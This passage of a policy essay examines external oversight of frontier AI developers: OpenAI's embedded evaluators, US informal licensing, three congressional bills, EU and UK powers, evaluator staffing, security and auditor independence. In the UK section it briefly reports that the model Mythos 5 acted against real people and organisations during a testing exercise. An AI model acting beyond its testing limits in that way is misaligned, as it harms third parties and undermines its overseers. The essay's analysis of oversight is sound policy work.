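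Written rules agreed in advance would help. They could specify which subjects employees may discuss, who settles doubtful cases, and that nobody will be penalised for answering an evaluator's question honestly. OpenAI has since adopted some rules of this kind. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with protocols for employee discussions, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

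NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed because they thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of 12 September, but calls the four partners credible and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord. A company that makes two promises can therefore claim to have kept its word by meeting only the weaker one.

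### The American government's informal licensing

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

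*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article of October 2026, treats the administration's framework as a licensing system in practice. The framework gives the government the main power of a licensing regulator, without the published standards, written reasons and routine appeals that normally limit one. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Developers therefore can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether the government is checking for misuse, for a model's own misconduct or for something else.

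A related worry is that the federal testing centre has two jobs that can easily conflict, because it tests the AI industry's products at home and defends the industry abroad. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also gave the centre the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

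The centre's September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how this can affect trust in its work. The evaluation found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. Those findings may well be right, but Lutnick used the announcement to warn against relying on foreign AI, which gave readers reason to wonder whether the centre would have published the opposite result. The centre also has a reason not to annoy American developers, because its dealings with them are voluntary.

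### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
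| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | In its revised form, it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies; developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

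The MONITOR Act would do the most for predictable behaviour, because a developer would have to convince the regulator before selling a model. Approval before release would do much less for detection and disclosure, because customers would not yet have had a chance to misuse the model. The regulator could examine a company's plans for monitoring customers, but not the results.

The SAFE AI Act could do more there. A government evaluator inside the company could look at account bans and incident records every week, if the final text gave access to them. The Act's liability rule fits misuse less well. A hospital could probably invoke the rule if an agent attacked it by mistake, but if an extortionist directed the attack, the developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the extortionist intended it.

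Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block a model without having set binding standards. That gives the government more room to respond to new dangers, but it could also bring back some of the uncertainty of June 2026, when companies had no rule to comply with.

### Powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In Europe, the AI Office can act without first persuading the company. The AI Act gives it a sequence of powers over general-purpose models:

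1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if a scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including to its source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and as a last resort to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

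The European Commission can fine a developer for obstructing any of these steps, so the AI Office, unlike METR, doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. But it generally acts after a model is on sale, because the Act requires no approval before release. Enforcement began four months ago, and nobody can yet say how thoroughly the office will check OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the questions it asked them in October.

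The United Kingdom has skilled testers but little legal power over developers. Its AI Security Institute has tested models from the leading American developers by agreement, and no British law obliges a developer to give it access or act on its findings. During the institute's exercise with Mythos 5, the model acted against real people and organisations, which showed that someone also needs to check a testing body's own precautions.

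On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Without a statute, the compact would add voluntary commitments by governments to the voluntary commitments Britain already has.

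### Political control

Someone with the power to block a model can use it against a company the government dislikes, or to spare one it favours. The Trump administration's relations with Anthropic make this danger more than theoretical. All three bills would put the new regulator in the department that withdrew Anthropic's models.

But the withdrawal happened without any of these bills, and refusing to create a regulator would leave the government with the blunt powers it already has. A statute could limit those powers by requiring published criteria and written reasons and by letting a company appeal to a court. Independent evaluators would also help, because a minister who banned one model and approved a similar one would have to justify the difference when test results for both were public. Neither protection is complete, and a regulator outside the Commerce Department would be safer than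 one inside it.

### Too few experts

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and several overseers are competing for them. According to its website, METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Gyges says METR has about 35 employees and thinks that is far too few to check a company with thousands.

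Oversight would need fewer people than this suggests. If each of the six companies that signed the accord had a permanent team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would total 15 people. Separate teams for detection, disclosure and predictable behaviour would bring the total to 45. That is more than METR's entire staff, but a government could easily afford it. For comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

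Keeping such people is harder than paying for them, because the companies they inspect also want to hire them. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have assessed would reduce the problem, but it would also make evaluation work less attractive to people who might want to move later.

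### Secrecy and security

Companies object that giving an outsider deep access creates another way for secrets to leak. METR has had two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

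Evaluators can reduce the risk by working in the company's offices and taking away only their conclusions. The public then has to trust those conclusions, as it did in November, but a small group with legal powers could still see the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no company redacted information that was important to the conclusions, apart from the exceptions METR noted (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

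The commercial argument for secrecy is also weaker for misuse. Anthropic redacted evidence that might have helped its rivals improve their models faster. Rivals would learn almost nothing of that kind from a 60% detection rate for fraud, although fraudsters could use it to estimate their chances of being caught. To reduce that risk, auditors could publish a range or wait until the company has fixed the worst gaps.

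Users' privacy is a stronger reason for care, because checking misuse detection means reading conversations. An auditor could use records with the names removed and screen them with software first, but would still have to read some in full. More people would then see the conversations of innocent users whom the classifier flagged by mistake.

### The cost of waiting for approval

An approval requirement delays good models along with bad ones. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in roughly five months. Three 30-day reviews would take up three months of such a period, unless the regulator worked alongside the company's own testers. A delay can also keep customers on a more dangerous version. Mythos 5.1 did much less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations, so on that evidence holding it back would have been a mistake.

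A time limit would answer much of this objection. In American merger control, companies must notify the government of a large deal and then wait, usually for 30 days. They can then go ahead unless the authorities ask for more information or go to court. A regulator could treat AI models the same way, and review minor updates faster if they do better on the same safety tests. The regulator would sometimes let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time, so monitoring after release would be more important.

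Legislation is also slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace continues, Anthropic's models would improve in that time as much as they once did in three years.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who disappoints a client may lose the contract. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, it earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for services other than auditing.

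METR doesn't take fees from AI companies, but Gyges argues that it still isn't independent. It accepts free tokens, which can be worth a lot, and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. It also needs the companies' permission for its next study, and has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. These are good reasons for caution, though METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. In both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so they don't show whether METR would publicly dispute a company's conclusion that the risk is low.

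A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors get their work can matter a lot. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) followed 473 of these factories over two years. Half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later paid more for accurate reports.

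In an experiment on pollution audits, auditors under the usual system routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a company's ability to detect misuse.

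Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor and writes the standards for its own controls, which is close to the old Gujarat system. Without a new law, the companies could instead pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a sample of the seeded tests.
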